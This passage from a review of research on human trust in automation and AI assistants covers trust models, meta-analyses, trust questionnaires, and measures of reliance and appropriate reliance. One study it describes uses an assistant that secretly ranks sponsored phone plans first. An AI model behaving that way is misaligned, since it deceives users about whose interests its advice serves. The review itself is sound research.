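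Patton approaches the same condition by contrasting automation that is always present with automation that people can choose to use. In her summary of earlier research, trust, accuracy, task difficulty and experience all affect how much people depend on automation that is always present. A smaller group of studies had suggested that when use is optional, the combination of trust and self-confidence affects dependence, but accuracy and difficulty do not.

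Patton ran three experiments in which using the automation was optional. In the first, people managing a simulated warehouse used the automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in themselves, and making the task harder made no difference. In the second, people had to identify hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In the third, which used the same task, use was affected by perceived workload and by changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence. So difficulty can matter when people are free to choose, provided they notice it. However, Patton did not vary whether use was optional, so her experiments support the idea that trust matters when people have a choice but cannot show that it matters more than when use is compulsory.

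Her results also bear on the comparison between the machine and oneself. Gao and Lee had put that comparison into a formula, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set out. In its simplest form, a person's preference for automation over manual control is

P = T − S

where T is trust and S is self-confidence. Suppose two clerks each expect the assistant to be right 80% of the time. One expects to be right 90% of the time on her own, the other 60%. Their preferences are −10 and +20, so they make opposite choices with identical trust. Across a group of clerks as varied as this, trust alone would predict use poorly. But if the more confident clerk's trust rose from 88% to 92%, her preference would switch from manual work to the assistant, so near that threshold a small change in trust makes all the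 difference. Being able to compare oneself with the machine can weaken the relationship across a group of people and sharpen it within one person.

Hoff and Bashir list self-confidence among the situational sources of trust, whereas Gao and Lee weigh it against trust. If Ana becomes surer of her own judgement and stops using the assistant, we can't tell from her behaviour alone whether she trusts it less or trusts it as much as before but prefers to do the work herself.

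The subtraction formula is also incomplete. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe and colleagues asked railway signallers about a system that sets train routes automatically. Most considered it less competent than themselves. The formula predicts that they would prefer manual control, yet they did not switch the system off entirely. They agreed that it works well in normal running and strongly disagreed that it works well during disruption. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers may trust the system in some situations and take over in the rest. A system that is less competent than its user can still be worth using if it saves work on the easy cases.

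The other two conditions appear in earlier work by Lee and See, who wrote that trust guides reliance when complexity and unanticipated situations make it impractical to understand the automation completely. Ana needs little trust to use a spreadsheet because she can work out what it will do with a column of figures, but she cannot work out what a language model will do with an ambiguous invoice. In a familiar situation she can also follow habit or a written procedure, which she can't do in a new one. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite work by Sanders and others as evidence that trust and reliance are more strongly related when military autonomous systems are more complex and the situation is more novel.

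This is still little evidence for four general claims. A convincing test would change both people's trust and one of the conditions in the same experiment, then estimate b3.

### What the meta-analyses add

Researchers have pooled results across studies to estimate the relative size of these factors' effects. In a meta-analysis of trust in robots, Hancock and others (2011) grouped the influences on trust by whether they came from the person, the robot or the environment. McGrath and colleagues report that the robot's characteristics had the most influence, while the person and the environment contributed little.

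Schaefer and others (2016) did the same for automation more broadly. They took 164 group comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. On average, the factors shifted trust by 0.48 standard deviations in the group comparisons, and their average correlation with trust was 0.34. Both are medium-sized effects.

| | Average difference between groups (standard deviations) | Average correlation |
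|---|---|---|
| Characteristics of the person | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Characteristics of the automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Environment | Too few results | Too few results |

In the group comparisons, characteristics of the person matter nearly as much as those of the machine. In the correlations they matter much less, explaining about 3% of the variation in trust, compared with about 17% for the automation (these percentages are the squared correlations). The reason is uncertain because the group comparisons and correlations draw on different studies. Experimenters may compare groups that differ sharply, such as trained and untrained users, while correlations reflect the smaller differences among ordinary participants.

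A meta-analysis by Kaplan and others, first published in 2021, found that the person and the environment mattered more for trust in AI than Hancock had found for robots. Competence, expertise, culture, gender, the level of risk and the length of time a person had worked with the system all had strong effects. Performance and reliability also mattered.

None of these analyses tests whether trust has three layers, and they group the factors differently from Hoff and Bashir. For instance, they count both gender and expertise as characteristics of the person, while Hoff and Bashir assign gender to dispositional trust and expertise to situational trust. The analyses do support most of the factors on Hoff and Bashir's list. Support is weakest for the external half of the situational layer, because Schaefer and others could not estimate the size of its effect.

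A factor that predicts trust does not necessarily predict reliance. In *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, Hass (2019) found that users' characteristics predicted their trust attitudes in a medical screening task, but not their use of the automation. If that result is typical, a company that chose trusting employees to work with its software would see higher trust ratings on its questionnaires, but no more use of the software.

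The differences between robots and AI lead McGrath and colleagues to object that existing models present a single set of factors as though it applied to any technology. A factor can matter for one technology and not another, or matter more for one than the other. Human-like features, for example, may increase trust in robots more than in software without a body. On this view, Hoff and Bashir's table is a reasonable starting point, but its factors need to be reweighted for each kind of system.

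### Does disposition fade with use?

The layers would be more than labels if they behaved differently over time. Hoff and Bashir claim one such difference, that dispositional trust has its greatest influence before a person interacts with the system. Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues (2020), in *Do you still trust me?*, cite in support an earlier experiment in which people's disposition affected how trustworthy they thought the automation was before they used it, but not after extended use.

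Gibson and colleagues' own experiment fits the claim less well. They had 49 students lend real money to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, who then collected boxes in a virtual maze. The partner promised each time to return the loan and half the earnings, but kept the promise only in the first three rounds and broke it in the next two. Trust rose by 0.27 points per round, dropped by 1.06 at the first broken promise and fell again after the second. The students' dispositional trust predicted how their trust in the partner changed, so it still made a difference once they had direct evidence.

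This evidence is limited because the sample was small and the scales measured a tendency to trust other people, whereas Hoff and Bashir's dispositional trust concerns automation. Also, a partner that keeps the money fails in honesty rather than skill, and a trusting disposition may affect reactions to these two kinds of failure differently.

In Merritt's luggage scanner experiment, disposition mattered even while people were using the system, provided its performance was ambiguous. Perhaps clear evidence of how well a system performs weakens the influence of disposition, and people don't gain that evidence through use if they never find out whether the system was right.

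The results from Ulm support a distinction between trust before use and trust during use. Miller, Kraus and colleagues concluded that dispositional, initial and dynamic trust were distinguishable but depended on one another. In Kraus and colleagues' study, the information drivers received beforehand changed how a later malfunction affected their trust, so it helps to treat initial and dynamic trust separately.

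Both studies covered a first encounter. Roboticists have since used Hoff and Bashir's layers to model repeated work with the same robot, giving more weight to accumulated experience. McGrath and colleagues add the processes and phases of teamwork, arguing that people and AI systems that work together over time respond to each other's feedback. Researchers have mostly tested such models in simulation, so it is not yet clear how well they describe months of ordinary work.

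### Prediction or classification

Much of the model only classifies influences on trust. Under the model, Ana's trust depends on her culture, her workload, her mood, what she has heard and what she has seen. But the model has no rule for combining these factors, so every number in her story had to be invented. The colleague's praise could have raised her trust by one point or by 20, and either would have been equally consistent with the model. And if risk can either raise or lower trust, finding that risk made a difference does very little to confirm the model.

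Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report Kok and Soh's related complaint that several popular models of trust lack empirical support and do not correspond easily to existing measures. Hoff and Bashir's model does have evidence behind it, since they built it from 127 studies, but the studies that suggested the layers cannot also test them independently. The complaint about measurement does apply to the model. When Ana rates her trust at 88% after 40 invoices, that figure reflects her disposition, her state that afternoon and her experience of the assistant. A researcher can separate these only by also measuring her disposition beforehand and her trust at several points, as the Ulm group did in part.

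Still, experiments could disprove some of Hoff and Bashir's claims. Disposition might matter as much after 100 trials with clear feedback as before the first. A friendlier tone might raise trust without improving people's opinion of the system's performance, which would contradict the claim that design features work only through perceived performance. Trust might predict reliance equally well whether or not people have a choice. These predictions concern the model's least cited parts. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) observes that researchers mostly cite Lee and See for their distinctions, such as calibration and resolution, even though Lee and See also modelled how context and cognition affect trust. Researchers seem to treat Hoff and Bashir's layers similarly, citing the distinctions more than the predictions.

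### Assistants that converse

The model's distinction between performance and design is the hardest part to apply to a conversational assistant. Whether a fire alarm detects a fire is performance, and whether it beeps or speaks is design. But when an assistant explains a contract, the clarity of the explanation belongs to both. It is part of what the user wanted, and it is also a style of communication that may make a wrong answer more convincing. Users encounter performance and design together, though researchers can still separate them by giving people the same content in different tones.

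Conversation also changes what users can observe. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares an assistant built on a language model with a graphical dashboard, both supporting decisions in industrial tasks. Earlier exploratory work by the same team had suggested that the assistant takes less effort to use than the dashboard but may make it harder to inspect the evidence behind an answer. The dashboard leaves a more visible path from the data to the decision. The team therefore predicted that reliance would differ between the two interfaces, but did not predict which one people would intend to rely on more. The three-layer model would not have settled this, because it includes both transparency and effort but provides no way to weigh one against the other.

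Initial and dynamic trust are also harder to separate. A developer may replace the model behind an assistant without changing the assistant's name or interface. Ana's record of 40 correct invoices then comes from the old version. With the new version, that record is closer to experience with a similar system, which Hoff and Bashir would count as initial learned trust, but she has no reason to treat it that way unless someone tells her about the change.

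Ana may also ask the same assistant about invoices, a rash and a quarrel with her landlord, so Pak et al.'s point about domains applies within a single system. She will usually find out whether the assistant was right about the invoices, but she may never find out whether its advice about the quarrel was right. If disposition matters most when performance is ambiguous, as it did with the luggage scanner, her general attitude to machines should soon stop affecting how much she trusts the assistant with invoices but continue to affect how much she trusts its advice about the landlord.

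## How trust and appropriate reliance are measured

Researchers measure trust in very different ways. In their paper on explainable AI, Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments on whether explanations increase trust. Lai and Tan had people spot fake hotel reviews with a machine's help and found that explanations increased trust, which they measured as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Cheng and others had people work out how an algorithm decided university admissions and found that explanations made no difference to trust, which they measured with a questionnaire. By Lee and See's definition, the first experiment measured reliance and only the second measured trust, so the results need not conflict.

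### The main questionnaires

Researchers most often measure trust in AI with a questionnaire for automated systems that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Jian and colleagues identified clusters of words that people link to trust in machines and drew 12 statements from them. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are favourable, such as "The system is reliable", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". Some researchers reverse the unfavourable ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12 into a single trust score. Others report separate scores for trust and distrust.

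Combining favourable and unfavourable statements into a single score can hide differences between respondents. Suppose a passenger in a self-driving car gives every favourable statement a 6 because the car drives well, and every unfavourable one a 6 because it makes her nervous. After the unfavourable answers are reversed, her average is 4.3. A passenger with no opinion who answers 4 throughout scores 4.0, so the two look nearly alike.

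In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether trust and distrust are better measured with one score or two. They showed 1,485 people two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed, for instance by saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. People trusted the working systems far more, as they should if the questionnaire measures trust. A single score fitted the answers poorly. Two scores fitted better, though one of the usual measures of fit still missed its target. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, which is strong but still allows for people like the nervous passenger.

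It is less clear that trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues report that trust correlated more strongly with positive feelings (0.41) than with negative ones (−0.32), while distrust correlated more strongly with negative feelings (0.46) than with positive ones (−0.17). However, some people give high ratings to almost any item, which alone could produce this pattern. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors, but warn that these may reflect only the mix of favourably and unfavourably worded items. It seems sensible to report both scores without assuming that they measure different things.

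McGrath and colleagues had 540 people read short stories about AI systems that had served them well or badly. Trust scores predicted whether people intended to follow the system, even after the researchers accounted for which version of the story each person read and their general tendency to trust. The study did not measure behaviour. One of the questionnaire's 12 statements, "I am familiar with the system", correlated only weakly with the rest, which is unsurprising, since people can be very familiar with a system they don't trust.

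They also produced a short form with three statements about the person's confidence in the assistant, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. None of these mentions integrity, yet the average score was 2.9 for an assistant that secretly put sponsored phone plans first and 5.3 for an honest one. But the dishonest assistant had also left the customer with an overpriced plan, so people may have scored it low for poor performance.

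Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2019) has 19 items in six groups. One group covers the system's reliability and competence ("The system works reliably"), and another covers trust itself ("I trust the system"). The other four cover how understandable the system is, how familiar it is, what its developers intend, and how readily the person trusts automation in general. Researchers can therefore study whether people who think a system is reliable also trust it, which they cannot do with Jian's single score. People rated an unreliable automated driving system lower than a reliable one, as they should if the questionnaire is valid. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an expert checklist, credits Körber with testing reliability and validity but not with a follow-up test of the six-group structure. It adds that two of the items were added after the analysis,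 so those tests do not cover them.

Unlike those two questionnaires, Malle and Ullman's Multidimensional Measure of Trust gives a separate score for whether a system is honest. The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists its 16 items, half for performance trust (such as "competent") and half for moral trust (such as "sincere"). If its plans worked, the assistant with the sponsored phone plans might score well on performance trust and badly on moral trust.

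Malle and Ullman's 2021 publication reported no test of validity, according to the database, but the pair had run a relevant experiment earlier, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*. They assigned 798 people to 32 versions of a scenario in which a robot's behaviour changed for better or worse, to test whether ratings of its reliability, capability, ethics and sincerity would change separately. They report evidence that people distinguish components of trust. Ullman's further work supported the broad division between performance and moral trust but split moral trust into three parts instead of two, so the evidence is stronger for the broad division than for the finer ones.

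### Why so many items ask about reliability

Seven of Jian's 12 statements describe the system, and five describe the person's own state, such as being wary or confident. None is about whether the person would let the system make a decision. This is partly because of how Jian and colleagues built the questionnaire, since "reliable" and "dependable" are among the first words people think of when they think about trusting a machine. Researchers also have a reason to ask about performance because Lee and See's theory treats beliefs about it as a basis of trust. And people can more easily say whether a chatbot in a video seemed reliable than whether they would depend on it with something at stake.

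*Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) separates three things that researchers call trust: a general propensity to trust, the perceived trustworthiness of a particular system, and the intention to rely on it in a particular situation. The questionnaire item "The system is reliable" measures perceived trustworthiness. Two nurses could both rate it 6 even though one would follow the software's diagnosis and the other, a specialist in the disease, would not. A questionnaire made up of such items would not measure this difference. That is less of a problem if trust is defined as an attitude, such as expecting the system to help, than if it is defined as a willingness to be vulnerable, because expecting a system to help is fairly close to thinking it reliable.

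If a questionnaire mostly records perceived trustworthiness, we need to know how people form that perception. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues propose in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* that people infer it from cues, much as they infer from talkativeness that a stranger is extraverted. For the judgement to be accurate, a cue must be relevant and available, and the person must detect it and use it properly. Suppose a diagnostic program can display how often it has been right about rashes. Even if the program's accuracy has not changed, a nurse may misjudge it if that figure is irrelevant to her case, if the program doesn't display it, or if she overlooks it or gives it less weight than the program's confident tone.

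Schlicker and colleagues add that judgements spread from person to person. If a certifying body approves the program, that approval becomes a cue for the hospital, and the hospital's decision to buy it becomes a cue for the nurse. Her rating of 6 may then reflect the certifier's opinion more than anything she has seen the program do.

### Measures of behaviour

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the system's. Agreement alone does not show that the person relied on the system. Suppose a person and a system each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 68% of the questions even if the person never sees the system's answers, because both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%.

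In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) had 112 people predict whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, first alone and then with a model's prediction. After each final answer, people rated how much they had relied on the model. In 29% of the trials where the person's answer matched the model's, they rated their reliance below 3 out of 7.

The switch rate avoids most of this problem by counting only cases where the person and the system first disagree. It is the share of those cases in which the person then adopts the system's answer. In Papantonis and Belle's experiment, ratings of reliance were 33% higher in trials where people switched, while ratings of trust were only 5.5% higher. Switching is therefore a better sign of reliance than agreement, but a poor substitute for asking people about their trust.

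To measure the switch rate, researchers must have people answer before they see the advice, and committing to an answer may make people reluctant to abandon it. People also sometimes change their minds on a second look, and researchers can estimate how often only by having some participants reconsider without advice.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which comes from research on how people take advice:

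Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

If someone values a flat at £200,000, sees an AI's estimate of £300,000 and settles on £260,000, the weight of advice is 60,000/100,000, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate. Because the formula ignores direction, a person who moved £60,000 away from the advice would also score 0.6, so researchers need to check for such cases.

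People's responses to alarm systems need two measures: compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting on an alarm. Reliance has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in the field: accepting the system's silence or its report that all is well. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and missed dangers give them a reason to rely less.

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, measured trust in an automated aid and agreement with it among airport screeners and students who searched X-ray images for guns and knives. The screeners confirmed 76% of the aid's alarms and accepted 96% of its all-clears, compared with 58% and 88% for the students. The two groups' trust scores on Jian's questionnaire did not differ significantly. The higher agreement rates do not show that the screeners depended more on the aid,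 because participants did not record an answer before seeing its cue, and trained screeners would often have found the weapon anyway.

### A worked example

None of these measures shows whether people followed the right advice. Suppose two users each disagree with an AI on 50 questions with two possible answers. The AI is right on 35 of them and wrong on 15, so each user's first answer is right on those 15. User A switches to the AI's answer on 30 of the 35 questions it got right and 12 of the 15 it got wrong. User B switches on 25 and 3, respectively.

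| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 42 of 50 (84%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Under-reliance: rejects right advice | 5 of 35 (14%) | 10 of 35 (29%) |
| Over-reliance: accepts wrong advice | 12 of 15 (80%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Right answers in the end | 30 + 3 = 33 | 25 + 12 = 37 |

A relied on the AI more than B and did worse. B did better by distinguishing good advice from bad, switching on 71% of the questions where the AI was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 51 percentage points. A's gap was only 6 points. Simply relying on the AI less would not necessarily have helped A, since a user who switched every time would have got 35 right, more than A but fewer than B.

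Whether B's result is better overall depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A rejected correct advice 5 times and accepted wrong advice 12 times, while B rejected correct advice 10 times and accepted wrong advice 3 times. B's result is better unless rejecting correct advice is at least 1.8 times as harmful as accepting wrong advice. Readers can't make this comparison if a study reports only the number of right answers.

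The percentages also depend on what the researcher divides by. In the table, over-reliance is a share of the cases in which the AI was wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, divide wrong switches by all initial disagreements, which would give 24% for A and 6% for B. On that definition, over-reliance can fall simply because the AI makes fewer mistakes, even if users are no better at spotting them. (Their appendix also prints the weight-of-advice formula upside down.)

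### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance and found three definitions of it. The traditional view, used in ten experiments, is based on whether people end up accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The appropriateness view (Schemmer et al., 2023), also used in ten, is based on whether people can tell right advice from wrong when it conflicts with their own answer. The dominance view (Cabitza et al., 2023), used in two, is based on whether the AI's influence on a person's decision helped or harmed it.

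When person and AI disagree on a two-option question, the views mostly differ in their labels:

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
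| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

"Beneficial over-reliance" is a confusing name for correcting one's own mistake. The appropriateness view gives two scores. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the last two rows in which the person kept the right answer. A scores 86% on relative AI reliance and 20% on relative self-reliance, and B scores 71% and 80%.

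The views differ in substance when the person and the AI agree from the start. Suppose B also answers 50 questions on which the AI gives the same answer, 45 of them right and 5 wrong, and keeps every answer. The traditional view counts the 5 shared mistakes as over-reliance, so B's rate doubles from 20% to 40% (8 of 20), although the AI misled B only three times. The appropriateness view leaves these cases out because nothing shows that the AI influenced B's answers. This is reasonable for studying influence, but the AI's agreement may have reassured B, who might otherwise have checked again and found the mistake. A hospital that wants to know how many of the AI's errors its staff fail to catch should count these cases too.

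Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores don't show whether reliance is appropriate. A trust score usually measures a general impression of a system, whereas appropriate reliance depends on judging each piece of advice. People may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, even when both are wrong, and they may rely on a system they don't trust because they have no better option. The worked example supports this argument, since both users might correctly believe that the AI is right in 70% of their disagreements, so that their trust is perfectly calibrated on average, and A would still get four fewer answers right. Raees and Papangelis did not pool the correlations between trust scores and appropriate reliance, so their case rests more on this reasoning than on a statistical result.

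Their preferred measures also have limits. All of them require a known right answer and a user who either accepts or rejects the advice, so they don't fit someone who asks a language model for a letter and rewrites half of it. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants or online crowd workers, often on tasks that had little to do with the participants' expertise.

### Asking about trust after every decision

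Researchers would learn more from a separate trust rating for each piece of advice than from one general score. If people rated correct advice higher than incorrect advice, as the clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment did, they could partly tell the two apart. Papantonis and Belle also asked people, after each of 16 decisions, how much they trusted the model's prediction in that case, how much they had relied on it and how well they understood it.

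But asking people how much they trust a system may change that trust. Someone who has just rated their trust in a prediction may examine the next one more carefully, or may follow the system's advice to stay consistent with a high rating. McGrath and colleagues caution that a 12-item questionnaire interrupts people's work with an AI and may influence it, which is why researchers usually save it for the end. Giving the questionnaire after each of 16 decisions would require 192 answers, compared with 48 for the three-item form.

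A shorter questionnaire interrupts less, but even one question can draw participants' attention to trust. Papantonis and Belle asked every participant about trust, so their results cannot show whether asking made a difference. A researcher could test this by giving all participants the same advice, asking a random half to rate their trust after each decision, and comparing how often each half switches to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong.

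## Laboratory studies of whether people who trust more rely more

In the best-known early experiments, people ran a simulated milk pasteurising plant. They could set the pumps by hand or leave them to an automatic controller, and they rated how much they trusted the controller. They made this choice many times, and researchers counted choosing automatic control as reliance, which they could then compare with the trust ratings.

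Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, report two experiments of this kind. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance. It is less clear that trust led to use. Patton lists a correlation between trust and use of −0.16 in one experiment and 0.71 in the other. Each comes from only six people, so even 0.71 is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to an almost perfect positive one (95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.97).

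In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) reprogrammed the plant and repeated the experiment with 12 students, then again with engineering students. Her participants' trust depended most on how dependable they thought the machine was, which contradicts Muir and Moray's findings about how trust develops. This disagreement is about what trust consists of and doesn't settle whether trust leads to use.

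John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar plant in a 1992 experiment with 18 operators. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use from that experiment, all slightly negative (−0.23, −0.18 and −0.17). Yet the time-series equation that Lee and See report accounted for most of the variance in operators' reliance. Habit may explain part of that fit, since someone who has the controller on now will probably have it on a minute later. The two results can also differ because the equation describes how operators' reliance changes over time, while the correlations show whether operators with more trust use the controller more than operators with less.

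### Trust minus self-confidence

In 1994 Lee and Moray linked use to trust minus self-confidence, written T − S in Gao and Lee's formula. This could explain why trust alone predicts use so poorly. If use followed this difference exactly, trust would correlate with use only as strongly as it correlates with the difference.

If trust and self-confidence are unrelated and vary equally from person to person, the correlation between trust and use is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the standard deviation of self-confidence is three times that of trust, the correlation drops to 1/√10, or about 0.32. The correlation also falls if people who trust the controller more tend to have more self-confidence. For example, if trust and self-confidence vary equally and correlate at 0.5, trust and use also correlate at 0.5. Trust could therefore appear to predict use only weakly even if trust and self-confidence alone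 determine use.

Patton cites a 1995 study by Victor Riley that found no correlation between how accurately people performed a task by hand and how much they used the automation. One possible reason is that people's self-confidence often exceeds their skill, especially on difficult tasks.

The order in which people try a task by hand and with the automation may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Moray and others found that operators who worked by hand first were more confident in themselves, which should make them favour manual control. De Vries and others found that trust minus self-confidence was lower among people who used the automation first, which should make that group favour manual control instead. Patton presents the two results as similar, but they imply opposite effects unless the order also affected trust.

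### Comparing one person with another

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and dependence, their word for reliance in the broad sense. The correlation across people was quite low on average, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

Patton's dissertation from the previous year, which contains an earlier version of the review, reports a weighted average correlation of 0.15 (0.13 in its discussion). The individual correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71. A correlation of 0.15 means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variance in dependence. If both are normally distributed, a person with above-average trust has about a 55% chance of above-average dependence, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

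The average is a rough estimate, partly because several of the 25 correlations it combines come from the same experiments and are not independent. One experiment by Chien and others supplies five of the correlations and about half of all the participants counted. The dissertation notes that one study reported its significant correlation but gave no figure for a non-significant one, which may have pushed the average up. Random measurement error probably pushed it down slightly. If the trust ratings and the measures of behaviour each had a reliability of 0.7, the underlying correlation would be about 0.21.

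Two more recent experiments found correlations between trust and compliance at least three times Patton's average. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave students advice from an imperfect automated aid as they steered a simulated ship to avoid collisions. The correlation was 0.45 among the 72 students in the first experiment, and 0.59 and 0.67 in the two groups of the second, which had 56 students in all. Pharmer and colleagues still call the relationship relatively weak because most of the variance in compliance remained unexplained.

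The way trust was measured may partly explain the correlation. Students rated their trust in a short questionnaire at the end of the session, just before reporting whether they had followed the aid's advice. Someone who remembers following the advice may report more trust to be consistent. The engineer Thomas Sheridan also suggested in 1989 that depending on automation can raise trust, because people want to trust the things they depend on. Either effect would produce a correlation even if trust had no influence on compliance.

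In the later experiment, the aid made no errors on easy problems but was wrong on 27% of medium ones and 41% of hard ones. Compliance fell from 81% on easy problems to 73% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones. Pharmer and colleagues also infer that the errors reduced trust, which in turn reduced compliance. That is plausible, but the students rated their trust only once, so the experiment can't show whether they trusted the aid less on hard problems.

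By contrast, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no relationship between trust and reliance among 17 US Army aviators. In each of four trials lasting about five minutes, the aviators performed four simulated tasks at once and could switch on automation for any of them. They rated their general tendency to trust automation before the trials and their trust in this system after each one. Neither rating predicted how long they kept the automation on.

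The task mattered much more than trust. Without being prompted, aviators switched the automation on in 59 of 68 trials for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking a target, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring the system. When prompted to use automation, they were more likely to agree if their workload was high. Aviators therefore had reasons to use automation other than trust. Trust may still have had an effect, because a correlation of 0.15 would usually go undetected in a study of this size. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant.

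### Trust and checking

Trust may show more in how closely people watch a system than in whether they use it. An operator may have to leave the automation on but can still check it constantly. In Patton's dissertation, trust and monitoring had an average correlation of −0.31, so people who trusted more monitored less. She excluded a study in which people clicked to see more information before deciding, because clicking takes more effort than glancing. With that study included, the average is −0.14. The −0.31 also comes from only three correlations, two from the same 35 drivers and one from six operators.

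*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and also found that people with more trust looked at the automated task less often. This held only for trust based on the system's performance, not for trust based on its process or purpose, the other two bases in Lee and See's theory. This makes sense because looking at an automated task mostly shows whether it is going well, so knowing that the system's designers meant well gives a person little reason to look less often.

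Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, with less monitoring taken as a sign of more trust. But people also look away because they are busy. She describes a study by Karpinsky and others in which a higher workload made people both look at the automated task less and trust it less. A researcher who inferred trust from eye movements alone would have wrongly concluded that trust had risen.

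Trust can matter to operators even if it doesn't change how they use a system. Patton points out that someone who has to depend on a system they don't trust may find the work more stressful and may check the system with attention they need for another task.

### Comparing one condition with another

Experimenters can vary a system's reliability and measure whether trust and dependence change with it. Patton and Wickens found that both rose with reliability, but trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

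Average trust and average dependence can rise together across conditions even when the correlation across people is low. Suppose that making an aid more accurate raises everyone's trust by 0.8 standard deviations and everyone's dependence by 0.4. Both averages rise, but the differences between participants stay the same, so trust predicts who depends most on the aid no better than it did before. Because dependence rises only half as much as trust, a designer who expected use to rise as much as trust ratings would overestimate the increase in use.

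Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, varied risk. Forty people watched videos on a tablet in a driving simulator while an automated system steered and maintained the speed. The first drive was in sunny weather. In the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes swerved slightly towards the lane marking, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how well the drive went.

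| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the videos | 42% | 27% |

All three measures changed in the direction expected if drivers adjusted their reliance to their trust. The standardised change was largest for trust (1.78), smaller for takeovers (1.13) and smallest for monitoring (0.72), so trust again changed more than behaviour.

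However, a driver may take the wheel in heavy rain because a crash would be costly, whatever they think of the system. The slight swerves also made the system seem to drive worse, so part of the fall in trust may have been a response to its performance. Every driver also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues reply that trust usually grows with use, which would have made the fall in trust smaller. This is a reasonable answer for trust, but drivers may also have tired of the videos by the second drive.

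In a third drive, the system twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust immediately fell by about a third, whether these failures came early or late in the drive, then gradually recovered. Drivers watched the road more after a failure, but there was no sign that this extra attention faded as slowly as trust recovered. Someone who measured only trust or only attention would therefore have misjudged the other for a while.

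Dependence can also change when trust does not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, showed people images of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and asked which colour was more common. People answered, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then change their own. For one group the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Among the 80 people included in the analysis, the rate at which people switched their answers tended to rise in the first group and fall in the second. Trust, which people rated every ten trials, did not change significantly in either group.

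This is the reverse of Patton and Wickens's pattern, but the switch rate can follow the aid's accuracy without any change in trust. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on their own, and the aid's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. When the aid is 50% accurate, the person is wrong in 30% of their disagreements, and when it is 100% accurate, the person is wrong in all of them. People are often less sure of wrong answers, so suppose they switch in 40% of the disagreements where they are wrong and 30% of those where they are right. Their switch rate will rise from 33% to 40% as the aid improves, even if their trust in it stays the same. Holland and colleagues found changes about this small, two or three percentage points per block of 50 trials, and neither group's trend was clearly significant by itself.

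### Trust just before each decision

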